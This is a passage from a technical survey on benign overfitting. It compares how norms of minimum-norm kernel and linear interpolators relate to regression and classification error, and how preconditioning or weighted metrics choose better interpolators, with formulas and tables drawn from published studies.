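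The result also depends on the labels being a linear function of the features. If the labels depend on the spike and the rest of the input with different weights, benign overfitting occurs only if the test and training distributions differ. Li and Sonthalia trained three-layer neural networks on data of this type and on MNIST images with an added spike. Alignment again helped in some settings and hurt in others.

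Adding an explicit ridge penalty did not remove the catastrophic range in their experiments, which makes sense if the weights are already too small. Enlarging the weights works much better. *Shrinkage to Infinity* shows that this helps when the target lies along strong directions more than a random vector would, after allowing for noise. In the second row of the table, multiplying the weights by the best factor, about 1.96, raises the squared norm from 0.52 to 1.98 and lowers the excess error from 25 to about 1.

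## Classifiers that fit noisy labels exactly

A classifier only has to get the sign of its output right, so it can be accurate even when its squared error is large. Classification error is therefore a second kind of test error to compare with the norm. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) trained kernel classifiers until they fitted every label, including wrong ones, and measured their test errors and RKHS norms.

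### Kernel machines with zero training error

They used the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is smooth, and the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), which has a kink at x = x′. On six real datasets they solved for the minimum-norm interpolator directly. They also ran an accelerated form of stochastic gradient descent and recorded the test error after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data. The table gives test errors as percentages.

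| Dataset | Gaussian, best pass | Gaussian interpolator | Laplacian interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50.7 | 51.6 | 48.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.8 | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| TIMIT (speech sounds) | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.5 |
| HINT-S (speech in noise) | 13.1 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 36.2 | 38.8 | 34.0 |

Stopping early would have helped the Gaussian kernel by 2.6 percentage points on 20 Newsgroups and by less than one point everywhere else.

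Interpolators might do well on clean data only because there is little noise to fit, so Belkin, Ma and Mandal replaced 10% of the MNIST labels with random ones. A random label is correct one time in ten, so 9% of the labels become wrong, and no classifier can have an error much below 9% on test data with the same noise. The table compares the interpolators with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image.

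| Training images | Gaussian, clean | Gaussian, 10% noise | Laplacian, clean | Laplacian, 10% noise | Neighbour, clean | Neighbour, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.4 | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.1 | 14.6 | 28.9 |
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 14.0 | 4.9 | 13.9 | 7.7 | 22.8 |
| 15,000 | 2.1 | 12.2 | 2.4 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 21.2 |

A fixed classifier with an error of e on clean labels has an error of 9% + 0.9e on the noisy ones. With 15,000 images, the Gaussian interpolator trained on clean labels would therefore have an error of 10.9% on noisy test data. The one trained on noisy labels had an error of 12.2%, so fitting the noise raised its error by about 1.3 percentage points. The same calculation gives increases of 0.3 points for the Laplacian kernel and 8 points for the nearest neighbour. Even with 80% of the labels corrupted, the kernel classifiers performed well above chance.

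### Noise changes the norm more than the error

Belkin, Ma and Mandal measured the norms of Gaussian-kernel classifiers on two synthetic datasets with 50 input dimensions. In one, the class means were ten standard deviations apart along the first coordinate, so the classes were effectively separable. Adding 1% label noise to this dataset raised the norm more than tenfold. The test error with this noise was about 1%, which they describe as the best possible.

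In the other dataset the means were only two standard deviations apart, and even the best classifier makes errors 15.9% of the time. Here extra label noise hardly changed the norm. The real data showed the same contrast: 1% noise greatly increased the norm on MNIST, which has clean labels, while 10% made only a marginal difference on TIMIT, where the task is much more ambiguous. (The kernel matrices were nearly singular, so the reported norms are lower bounds on the true ones.)

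The formula ‖ŵ‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y explains both patterns. Let ȳ be a vector of clean ±1 labels and flip each one independently with probability p. The average squared norm becomes

(1 − 2p)²·ȳᵀK⁻¹ȳ + 4p(1 − p)·Tr K⁻¹.

A smooth kernel has many tiny eigenvalues, so Tr K⁻¹ is very large. If this trace is 10,000 times the clean squared norm, flipping 1% of the clean labels multiplies the norm by about 20. But if 15.9% of the labels are already wrong, flipping another 1% at random only raises the factor 4p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of wrong labels, from 0.535 to 0.553. The squared norm then grows by about 3%.

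Tiny eigenvalues also slow gradient descent. On MNIST, the Gaussian kernel needed 20 passes to fit the original labels and 873 to fit random ones. The Laplacian kernel, whose eigenvalues decay more slowly, needed 4 and 7. Yet the two kernels had similar test errors, with or without noise, so the difficulty of fitting noise is a poor guide to how much the noise harms predictions.

### A lower bound on the norm

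Belkin, Ma and Mandal also prove that the norm must grow with the amount of noisy data. Suppose the inputs lie in a bounded region of d dimensions, the labels are noisy, and a function h in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel classifies the n training examples correctly with a margin t, so that yᵢh(xᵢ) > t. Then, with high probability,

‖h‖ > A·exp(B·n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants that depend on t. The bound applies to any such function, however it was trained. The margin condition is necessary because otherwise one could shrink the norm by multiplying h by a small constant, without changing any predicted class.

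The proof compares training and test values of the hinge loss, max(0, t − y·h(x)).

1. The training loss is zero, because every example has a margin above t.
2. The test loss can't be zero. If a fraction p of labels are flipped at random, the best strategy is to output t with the correct sign, which costs 2t on each flipped label. The average loss is therefore at least 2pt.
3. The class of functions with norm at most R must therefore be rich enough to allow a gap of 2pt. Its richness at a resolution γ is the fat-shattering dimension V, the largest number of points at which functions in the class can go above or below chosen thresholds by γ in every possible pattern. With high probability, the gap is at most C₁γ + C₂√(V/n) for every function in the class. Choosing γ small enough then forces V to be at least a constant times n.
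4. For Gaussian kernels, V is at most of order log^d(R/γ), because a much larger norm buys only slightly finer detail. So log^d(R/γ) must be at least of order n, and solving for R gives the theorem.

Most norm-based bounds for kernel methods limit the gap between training and test error to something like C₁ + C₂‖h‖^a/n^b. If the norm grows faster than every power of n, these bounds go to infinity. Some bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but they include a nonzero accuracy parameter, and Belkin, Ma and Mandal argue that such bounds don't apply to exact interpolators. In their high-noise experiments, a useful bound would also need very precise constants to fall between the best possible error and the error of random guessing.

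*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes a related argument that doesn't involve the norm. An interpolator has zero training error and its test error can't be below the noise level, so no bound on the gap between the two can be below the noise level either, however much data there is. The paper calls such bounds vacuous. That is too strong if the constants are exact, since the repaired norm bounds for regression tend to the noise level, which is the lowest value any bound could have.

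The theorem's "nearly exponential" lower bound is weaker than it sounds, because n is raised to the power 1/d. In 50 dimensions, n^(1/50) rises only from 1.15 to 1.32 as n goes from a thousand to a million. For MNIST, with 784 dimensions and 60,000 images, n^(1/d) is 1.014. Wang, Sonthalia and Hu (2024) point out in *Near-Interpolators* that the lower bound doesn't go to infinity if n is only polynomial in the dimension. The theorem guarantees divergence when d is fixed and n becomes huge, but the experiments aren't in that regime. Good performance is also less certain when n is much larger than d. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that nearly all results on benign overfitting in neural networks need far more dimensions than data points. The measured jump in the norm is therefore better evidence against norm-based bounds than the theorem is.

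Wang, Sonthalia and Hu prove a version for linear regression in which n grows in proportion to the number of features. If the feature covariance has eigenvalues k^(−α) with α above 1, and ridge regression reaches a fixed training error below the noise level, the squared norm of the weights grows at least like n^α. The trace of the covariance stays finite, so the squared norm times the trace, divided by n, grows at least like n^(α−1), while the test error converges to a finite value.

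### A mistake bound based on the norm

Nevertheless, the norm can guarantee good classification in some settings. Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, add training examples one at a time. Let fᵢ be the minimum-norm interpolator of the first i examples, and let dᵢ be the distance from the feature vector of example i to the span of the earlier ones. Then

(yᵢ − fᵢ₋₁(xᵢ))² = dᵢ²·(‖fᵢ‖² − ‖fᵢ₋₁‖²).

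The left side is the squared error on an example before the model is fitted to it. To fit this example without changing the predictions on earlier ones, the weights must move along the part of its feature vector orthogonal to the earlier feature vectors. This part has length dᵢ, so correcting an error of e requires a step of length |e|/dᵢ. The step is orthogonal to the old weights, so the identity follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

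If no feature vector is longer than R, every dᵢ is at most R. Adding up the identity then gives

Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ₋₁(xᵢ))² ≤ R²‖fₙ‖² = R²·yᵀK⁻¹y.

Predicting the wrong sign for a ±1 label gives a squared error of at least 1, so R²·yᵀK⁻¹y also bounds the number of mistakes. This holds for any sequence of examples for which the interpolators exist. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, dividing the expected value of the bound by n bounds the error rate of the best interpolator in the sequence. The same bound applies to the last interpolator if the error rate never rises as examples are added.

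The bound is useful when the squared norm grows more slowly than n. Liang and Recht give an example with two Gaussian classes centred at distance μ on either side of the origin, in a space with ψ times as many dimensions as examples. The noise has a total variance of 1, spread equally over all dimensions. For large n, the total number of mistakes is at most

(μ + 1)²·ψ/((ψ − 1)μ²).

With μ = 1 and ψ = 2 this is 8, however large n is. The classes hardly overlap here, because very little of the noise lies along the line between their centres.

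Label noise weakens the bound. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are at least 1/R², so by the formula for flipped labels the bound on the error rate is on average at least 4p(1 − p). This is 0.04 when 1% of labels are flipped and 0.36 when 10% are flipped. Above about 15% it exceeds 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. These figures count only the formula's noise term, 4p(1 − p)·Tr K⁻¹, at its smallest possible value. For a smooth kernel that term is far larger, because each diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is 1/d², where d is now the small distance from one example's feature vector to the span of all the others.

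The mistake bound is therefore consistent with the result of Belkin, Ma and Mandal. It still holds for a Gaussian kernel with noisy labels, but it can exceed the number of examples because the identity divides each squared error by dᵢ², which can be very small. If a new feature vector lies almost in the span of the earlier ones, with dᵢ² = 10⁻⁶, a squared error of 4 on a flipped label adds four million to the squared norm. Multiplying that increase by dᵢ² would recover the squared error exactly, but the bound uses R² instead, so when R = 1 this one wrong label adds four million to the bound.

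### When regression gives the maximum-margin classifier

The minimum-norm interpolator minimises squared loss, which seems an odd choice for classification. Support vector machines instead use the shortest w for which yᵢ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ 1 on every training example. This maximises the margin, 1/‖w‖. The examples where equality holds are called support vectors.

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021) show in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that with enough features, every training example becomes a support vector. This means yᵢ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ = 1 for every i. For ±1 labels, this is equivalent to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ = yᵢ, so the maximum-margin classifier is the minimum-norm interpolator.

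The interpolator is ŵ = Φᵀα, with α = K⁻¹y. The maximum-margin solution is a combination of the vectors yᵢΦ(xᵢ) with nonnegative coefficients. The two solutions coincide when yᵢαᵢ is nonnegative for every example. This condition holds if the feature vectors are nearly orthogonal and have similar lengths, because K is then close to a multiple of the identity and α is close to a multiple of y.

Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, for n examples with P isotropic Gaussian features, P > 10n·ln n + n − 1 is enough with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For 50 examples, that is about 2,000 features, though their experiments suggest that fewer would be enough. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, so with enough features the usual training losses all lead to the same decisions.

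### Survival and contamination

Training may give the same weights for both tasks, but the two kinds of test error depend on them differently. Take independent Gaussian features with variances sⱼ, and suppose the target is a single feature t, scaled to have variance 1. A regression model has to predict this value and a classifier only its sign. Muthukumar and colleagues describe the fitted weights with two numbers:

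SU = √sₜ·ŵₜ  and  CN = √(Σ_{j≠t} sⱼŵⱼ²).

The survival SU is the fraction of the true signal that remains in the fitted model. The contamination CN is the typical size of the contribution from all the other features on a new input. The prediction is therefore SU·U + CN·V, where U is the true value and U and V are independent standard normal variables. The excess squared error is

(1 − SU)² + CN².

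The predicted sign is wrong when V/U < −SU/CN. The ratio of two independent standard normals has a Cauchy distribution, so the classification error is

½ − (1/π)·arctan(SU/CN).

Low regression error requires SU close to 1 and CN close to 0, whereas classification error depends only on their ratio. If SU = 0.1 and CN = 0.01, the squared error is 0.81, not much better than the 1 from predicting zero everywhere, but the classifier is wrong only 3.2% of the time.

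### Two levels of variance

Muthukumar and colleagues use a covariance with two levels to find out when these cases occur. There are P = n^p features with total variance P, and n^r of them are strong. Together, the strong features account for a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance, so each has variance n^(p−q−r), while each weak feature has variance close to 1. The exponents satisfy p > 1, 0 ≤ r < 1 and 0 < q ≤ p − r. A larger q means less preference for the strong features, and at q = p − r the features are isotropic. The target is one of the strong features.

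As in regression with many weak features, the weak part of the kernel matrix acts as a ridge penalty, here of about P. The n training examples give a strong feature a total strength of n·n^(p−q−r), so its survival is approximately

SU = 1/(1 + n^(q+r−1)).

This tends to 1 if q < 1 − r and to 0 if q > 1 − r. In the second case, the weak features fit almost all of each label and contribute a contamination of about √(n/P) = n^(−(p−1)/2). The other strong features also contaminate the prediction, but by an amount that becomes negligible relative to the survival, because r is below 1. Comparing survival with contamination gives three regimes as n grows:

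- For q < 1 − r, the regression error and the classification error both tend to 0.
- For 1 − r < q < 1 − r + (p − 1)/2, the regression error tends to 1, the same as predicting zero everywhere, but the classification error tends to 0.
- For q > 1 − r + (p − 1)/2, the regression error tends to 1 and the classification error to ½.

With p = 3/2 and r = 1/2, for example, classification succeeds and regression fails when q is between 0.5 and 0.75. The theorem compares a regression model trained on real-valued labels with a classifier trained on their signs. Training on signs multiplies the survival by √(2/π), about 0.80, and flipping a fraction ν of the labels also multiplies it by 1 − 2ν. Neither factor depends on n, so the three regimes are the same for any noise level below one half.

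### Why one norm cannot track both errors

The same approximations give the norm. For noiseless ±1 labels, the squared norm times the trace of the covariance, divided by n, is about

1 − (2/π)·SU,

where SU is the survival for real-valued labels, before the factor of 0.80. This expression doesn't contain the contamination, which the classification error depends on just as much. The table uses 10,000 examples and 100 strong features. The norm columns and the classification error belong to the classifier trained on signs, and the regression error to the model trained on real values.

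| Features | Variance of each strong feature | Squared norm | Squared norm × trace/n | Regression error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.0046 | 0.46 | 0.007 | 3.6% |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.0094 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 29% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.000094 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 5.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 0.000100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

Norm times trace ranks the regression errors correctly, but it does not separate the second row from the third. Survival is the same in both, but the third row spreads the noise over a hundred times as many weak features, which cuts the classification error from 29% to 5.5%. The plain norm does worse. It differs by only 6% between the last two rows, although one is a good classifier and the other is no better than chance. The first row is also a good classifier, and its norm is far larger than either.

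Norm times trace over n is also essentially Liang and Recht's bound on the error rate, since every feature vector here has a squared length close to the trace. In the third row the bound is 0.94 and the true error rate is 0.055. The same quantity bounds the squared error against the ±1 labels quite accurately, since that error is about 0.89. It is a loose bound on the error rate because a typical output in this row is below 0.1 in size, so its squared error is close to 1 even when its sign is right.

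Flipping 10% of the training labels in the third row would raise the classification error, measured against the true signs, only from 5.5% to about 7%, and would raise the norm times trace over n from 0.94 to 0.96.

There is also a simpler reason why a norm can't track both errors. Doubling every weight doubles the norm and changes the regression error, but no predicted class changes. Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, study two classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ. For Gaussian data, the error on the true classes depends only on

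μᵀw/√(wᵀΣw),

which is unchanged when w is multiplied by a positive constant. The length in the denominator uses the metric Σ instead of the ℓ2 metric, and it matters only in relation to the overlap of w with μ.

They also find that a ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights, helps little when the labels are clean. Once the weak features supply enough implicit regularisation, a larger penalty can't improve this ratio by more than a constant factor, and in some examples the best penalty is negative. Flipped labels can make the fitted weights point in a very different direction, even though the guarantee on the ratio stays similar until μ becomes very large. That guarantee is one-sided, so it doesn't determine the actual error when labels are noisy. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) extends results on benign overfitting in maximum-margin classifiers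 to much weaker assumptions about the inputs, and finds a phase transition in the error bounds when labels are noisy.

### Testing a margin bound

Muthukumar and colleagues tested a standard margin bound. When every example is a support vector, the bound's main term is 4‖ŵ‖·√(Tr K)/n, four times the Rademacher bound for a ball of radius ‖ŵ‖. They fixed n at 32 and increased the number of features in two models.

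One model had isotropic features, with a single feature determining the label. In the other, every feature was the same scalar input plus independent noise, and the label was the sign of that input. In both models, adding features lowered the norm and so raised the margin. But the test error rose in the isotropic model, where the extra features obscured the useful one, and fell in the other, where they helped average out the noise.

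The bound stayed roughly constant in both models and was always above 1. For isotropic features, this is because ‖ŵ‖ is about √(n/P) and √(Tr K) is about √(nP), so their product is about n and the main term is about 4 for any number of features.

Muthukumar and colleagues conclude from this that margin-based bounds are "uninformative in sufficiently overparameterized settings". They also doubt that the margin predicts test error even qualitatively, since it moved in the same direction in both models while the errors moved in opposite directions. They still write that minimising the norm has important effects on generalisation, and that some suitable notion of a large margin may imply good generalisation in certain cases. But they argue that the evidence has to come from analysing the solution itself, because the existing bounds don't provide it.

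### More than two classes

Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022), in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, extend the two-level model to k classes. They fit one weight vector per class and predict the class with the highest output. Only about one example in k belongs to a given class, so survival falls by a factor of k. Contamination falls only by a factor of √k, because it depends on the square root of the total size of the labels. The ratio of survival to contamination therefore falls by a factor of √k, which is 10 for 100 classes.

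Classification can succeed where regression fails, as long as the number of classes grows slowly enough with n. Subramanian and colleagues prove this for part of the range of exponents and conjecture the exact boundary. They also expect that, with too many classes, classification can fail in some cases where the corresponding regression problem succeeds.

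## Choosing the metric before training

Gradient descent from zero finds the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm, but the ℓ2 norm isn't always the best one to minimise. Minimising another norm ‖w‖_A gives a different interpolator, which can predict better even though its ℓ2 norm is larger.

### From a metric to an interpolator

Recall that gradient descent from zero on the rescaled features A⁻¹Φ(x) finds the interpolator with the smallest rescaled norm ‖w‖_A. In terms of the metric g = AAᵀ, this is

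w = g⁻¹Φᵀ(Φg⁻¹Φᵀ)⁻¹y.

Preconditioned gradient descent reaches the same solution without rescaling the features. It multiplies every gradient by a fixed positive definite matrix P, so the steps are longer in some directions than in others. If training starts from zero, the weights remain a linear combination of the columns of PΦᵀ. The only interpolator of that form is PΦᵀ(ΦPΦᵀ)⁻¹y, which equals the solution above when P = g⁻¹. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) use this correspondence in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* to compare optimisers by the norms they minimise.

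The correspondence holds only when the preconditioner is a fixed matrix. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (2026) studies nonlinear preconditioners, including gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step. Training still converges to an interpolator, but which one it reaches generally depends on the step size as well as the preconditioner.

### One training point

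Take two independent features with variance 1 and a single training example with features (1, 1) and label 1. Training minimises w₁² + νw₂² among the interpolators, so g is diagonal with entries 1 and ν, and the formula gives

w = (ν, 1)/(ν + 1).

If the target is w* = (1, 0), the excess error is 2/(ν + 1)². The table also includes the target (0, 1), which fits the training label equally well.

| ν | Weights | Squared ℓ2 norm | Error if w* = (1, 0) | Error if w* = (0, 1) |
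|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

For the target (1, 0), the solutions in the first and last rows have the same ℓ2 norm, but one has 81 times the error of the other. The best of the three has a larger norm than the ℓ2 minimiser.

The average of the last two columns is the squared ℓ2 norm. If both targets are equally likely, this is also the expected error, so minimising the norm minimises the expected error. If the first target has probability 0.9, the best choice is ν = 9, which has an expected error of 0.18, compared with 0.50 for the minimum-norm solution.

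Label noise of variance 1 lowers the best ν from 9 to 7/3, because the fit also picks up an error equal to its squared ℓ2 norm, which favours ν = 1. The average error is 0.84 at ν = 7/3 and 1.00 at both ν = 1 and ν = 9.

### The best weighted ℓ2 penalty

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, work out the same compromise for many features and examples. They let P and n grow in a fixed ratio and treat the target as random. Let sⱼ be the variance of the features along direction j, bⱼ the average squared true weight in that direction, and νⱼ the penalty on it. The metric has the same eigenvectors as the feature covariance Σ. Without a ridge penalty, their formula for the total test error, including the noise in new labels, becomes

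[σ² + Σⱼ sⱼbⱼ(1 − qⱼ)²] / [1 − (1/n)Σⱼ qⱼ²],

where qⱼ = (sⱼ/νⱼ)/(sⱼ/νⱼ + κ) is the fraction of the true weight that the fit recovers on average. As before, κ takes the value that makes these fractions add up to n. Choosing a metric therefore amounts to sharing a total of n among P directions.

If there is only noise to fit, the best metric minimises Σⱼ qⱼ², which happens when the fractions qⱼ are equal. This requires νⱼ proportional to sⱼ, so the best metric is Σ itself. If there is no noise, the best choice is νⱼ = 1/bⱼ, which heavily penalises weights that are usually small. This choice doesn't depend on the strengths of the features.

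Wu and Xu prove these two results, and show that with noise and signal together the best metric can lie between them. Minimising the formula over all the νⱼ gives the exact mixture:

1/νⱼ = bⱼ + σ²/((P − n)sⱼ).

Suppose there are 500 training examples and 1,000 features, half of them strong (variance 1) and half weak (variance 0.01). We consider two targets, each with variance 1, and noise with variance 0.1. The "strong" target has true weights of equal average size in every direction, so 99% of its variance lies along the strong features. The "weak" target has 99% of its variance along the weak features.

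| Metric in training | Squared ℓ2 norm, strong target | Excess error, strong target | Excess error, weak target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2.0 | 0.60 | 5.5 |
| Σ | 18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best mixture for the strong target | 3.5 | 0.35 | 1.7 |

For the strong target, the first two solutions have almost the same error even though one squared norm is nine times the other. The mixture has an intermediate norm and a much lower error. Without noise, the identity would be the best metric for this target, with an error of 0.10 compared with 0.50 for Σ.

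Wu and Xu prove that when the strength of a ridge penalty is tuned, νⱼ = 1/bⱼ is the best choice at any noise level, because the penalty already deals with the noise. This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variances bⱼ. For the strong target it is ordinary ridge regression, which lowers the error to 0.29. The best interpolator has a similar error of 0.35.

They also compare several fixed penalties on a covariance with eigenvalues 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the true weights are larger along the strongest features. The penalty 1/bⱼ has the lowest error with tuned ridge, at any ratio of features to examples. With two features per example, no noise and no ridge, the formula gives an error of 50% of the target's variance for the metric Σ, 34% for the identity and 24% for 1/bⱼ.

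### When preconditioning helps

Amari and colleagues compare gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which preconditions the gradient with the inverse Fisher information matrix. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, this matrix is proportional to the feature covariance Σ. Starting from zero, natural gradient descent therefore finds the interpolator with the smallest mean square output, while gradient descent finds the one whose weights have the smallest ℓ2 norm.

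Although Σ was a poor metric for bounding capacity, because the bound amounted to counting parameters, it is the best metric for limiting the error caused by noise. Amari and colleagues prove that noise adds at least σ²/(P/n − 1) to the error for every preconditioner in their class, and that natural gradient descent attains this minimum. Any part of the target that the features can't represent acts much like extra noise, so it also favours natural gradient descent.

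Without noise, whether gradient descent or natural gradient descent does better depends on alignment. Suppose the average squared true weight in direction j is bⱼ = sⱼʳ. At r = 0, all the weights have the same average size and gradient descent does better. At r = −1, every direction contributes equally to the target's variance and natural gradient descent does better. Amari and colleagues show that the better method changes at some r between −1 and 0, which is −1/2 for the covariance in the last table.

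They then tested these predictions on two-layer neural networks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with labels from a second, "teacher" network. As they added label noise, the error of gradient descent grew faster than that of natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent also had lower error once the teacher was complex enough or poorly enough aligned with the network being trained. At some noise levels, a preconditioner between the two did better than either. The trends agree with the linear theory, although the theory doesn't cover these networks.

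Preconditioning can also change how quickly the test error falls. Amari and colleagues show that, for kernel regression with early stopping, the preconditioner (Σ + αI)⁻¹ with a suitable α reaches the best possible rate of error in a number of steps proportional to log n, whereas gradient descent needs a number proportional to a power of n.

### A better starting point

A metric measures distance from zero, but zero may be a poor reference point. Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, look for the best interpolator among all those that are linear in the labels, allowing it to use Σ, the noise level and the average second moments B of the true weights. The answer has two parts:

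w₀ = BΦᵀ(ΦBΦᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹y,

w = w₀ + Σ⁻¹Φᵀ(ΦΣ⁻¹Φᵀ)⁻¹(y − Φw₀).

The first part is the ridge solution with penalty matrix B⁻¹, the best linear estimate of the target. It doesn't fit the labels exactly, so the second part adds the correction that fits them while changing the predictions on new inputs as little as possible. Natural gradient descent started from w₀ instead of zero finds this interpolator if it converges.

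In the one-point example with noise of variance 1 and a probability of 0.9 for the first target, the ridge solution is (0.45, 0.05). Its prediction at the training point is 0.5 too low. Adding 0.25 to each weight gives (0.7, 0.3), which is the solution for ν = 7/3.

If B and Σ are both multiples of the identity, the two-part formula reduces to the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator, whatever the noise level. In other cases the ℓ2 rule can be arbitrarily worse. Oravkin and Rebeschini prove this with an example in which its error from noise diverges while the best interpolator's stays bounded. Similarly, for the strong target in the last table, lowering the variance of the weak features from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the noise part of the ℓ2 interpolator's error from 0.5 to 5, but the best mixture still has a total error of about 0.33.

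### Smooth functions and Fourier features

In many problems we don't know the target but expect it to be smooth. Xie, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Overparameterization and generalization error*, turn this expectation into a metric. Their target is a random sum of D waves with frequencies 0, 1, …, D − 1. The average squared coefficient of frequency k is proportional to (k + 1)^(−2r), so a larger r means a smoother function. Training uses n equally spaced values without noise, fits the first p frequencies, and picks the interpolator that minimises

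Σₖ (k + 1)^(2q)|wₖ|².

At q = 0 this is the ordinary ℓ2 norm. A larger q penalises high frequencies more heavily.

On n equally spaced points, the waves with frequencies k, k + n, k + 2n and so on have identical values. The data therefore determine only the sum of their coefficients, as in the one-point example but with more features. The ℓ2 rule splits the sum equally between these frequencies, whereas the weighted rule splits it in proportion to (k + 1)^(−2q), so the lowest frequency gets most of it.

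When p is a multiple of n, the unweighted rule has an average error of

1 − n/p + (2n/p) × (the share of the target's variance at frequencies p and above).

With all the frequencies included, this is 1 − n/D regardless of how smooth the target is. Xie and colleagues give a longer formula for the weighted rule. The table gives the values of both formulas for their experimental setting of D = 1,024 and n = 64, with q = r. The last column shows the best ordinary least-squares fit with no more frequencies than data points. Predicting zero would give an error of 1.

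| Smoothness r | ℓ2 rule, 1,024 frequencies | Weighted rule, 1,024 frequencies | Best fit with at most 64 frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

Averages over 100 random targets closely matched the formulas. Xie and colleagues also prove that for q ≥ r ≥ 1, the best overparameterised fit beats the best underparameterised one.

In this comparison, a larger ℓ2 norm goes with a lower error. With all frequencies included, the average error for both q = 0 and q = r is exactly 1 minus the average squared norm of the coefficients. For r = 1, the weighted solution has a squared norm of 0.98, while the nearly useless ℓ2 solution has one of 0.06. Fitting a smooth function of two variables with the ℓ2 rule produced a set of sharp spikes.

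*A Generalized Weighted Optimization Method for Computational Learning and Inversion* (Engquist, Ren and Yang, 2022) adds noise and a second set of weights, which apply to the training errors. These data weights don't affect an interpolator, because all its training errors are zero, but the feature weights still affect how it fits noise. With r = q = 1 and all 1,024 frequencies, noise of variance σ² adds about 0.70σ² to the error of the weighted rule but only 0.06σ² to that of the ℓ2 rule, which spreads the noise over many frequencies. The weighted rule still has the lower total error until the noise variance exceeds about 1.4 times the target's variance.

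Equally spaced points are convenient but not essential. Li (2021), in *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation*, allows irregular points and a general penalty Σₖ ωₖ|wₖ|² on orthonormal features φₖ. If the weights ωₖ grow fast enough, the interpolants converge as p grows to the minimum-norm solution for the kernel

K(x, x′) = Σₖ φₖ(x)φₖ(x′)/ωₖ.

For Fourier features with equal weights, this sum doesn't converge, so there is no such kernel for the ℓ2 rule to approach.

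Li tested penalties of the form (1 + 4π²k²)^s on the function 1/(1 + 100x²), which has a narrow peak at zero, and averaged the results over 100 runs with 35 random points each. With s = 3 or 4, the overparameterised interpolants had a smaller maximum error than the best underparameterised fit. With s = 0, which is the ℓ2 rule, they oscillated wildly between the data points.

### What one has to know about the target

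All these gains depend on knowing something about the target. In the one-point example, ν = 9 works very well for one target and very badly for the other, and we can't tell from the training label which target is right. For this reason, Amari and colleagues call their result on the best preconditioner for clean labels a "no-free-lunch" characterisation. A wrong guess can do worse than predicting zero, as in the table with strong and weak targets, where the mixture designed for the strong target has an error of 1.7 on the weak one.

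But choosing a useful metric requires much less than knowing the target itself. The formulas use only the feature covariance, the noise level and the average squared size of the true weights in each direction. Some of this can be estimated from data.

We can estimate the covariance from extra unlabelled inputs because it doesn't depend on the labels. Amari and colleagues used 100,000 of them in their network experiments. The training inputs alone are not enough if we use their sample covariance directly, because the preconditioner (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ keeps the weights in the span of the training features, so training ends at the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator. Consistent with this, natural gradient descent behaved more like gradient descent in the experiments as the number of unlabelled images fell.

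The sizes of the true weights are harder to estimate. Wu and Xu suggest assuming that each size depends only on the strength of its feature, for example as a power of sⱼ, and choosing the power by cross-validation. In their simulations some powers beat ordinary ridge regression, though none can beat the penalty based on the true sizes. If strength carries no information about the size of the weights, the best choice of this kind is the identity, which gives the ℓ2 norm.

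Oravkin and Rebeschini estimated the covariance and the signal-to-noise ratio from the training data alone. When the true weights had the same average size in every direction, the resulting interpolator performed almost identically to the one that used the exact values. Wrongly assuming equal sizes also made little difference in their examples. These results are encouraging, but they come from particular simulations, and the two targets in the one-point example show that no such method can work for every problem.

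For smooth functions, the assumed smoothness doesn't have to be exact. Xie and colleagues found that values of q near r also worked well. Li proves that in one dimension, if the target has r continuous derivatives and the penalty is chosen for s, the maximum error is at most of order h^(min(r, s) − 1/2), where h is the largest distance from any location to the nearest data point. If s is greater than r, the constant in the bound is larger when the points are unevenly spaced, but the error still falls as the data become denser. In d dimensions the exponent is min(r, s) − d/2, and with n data points h shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so smoothness alone helps much less with high-dimensional inputs.

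### Beyond quadratic penalties

The best metric depends only on the average squares of the true weights. It is therefore the same for a target with many moderate weights as for one with a few large weights among many zeros, if their average squares are the same. An ℓ1 penalty, however, could benefit from the zeros.

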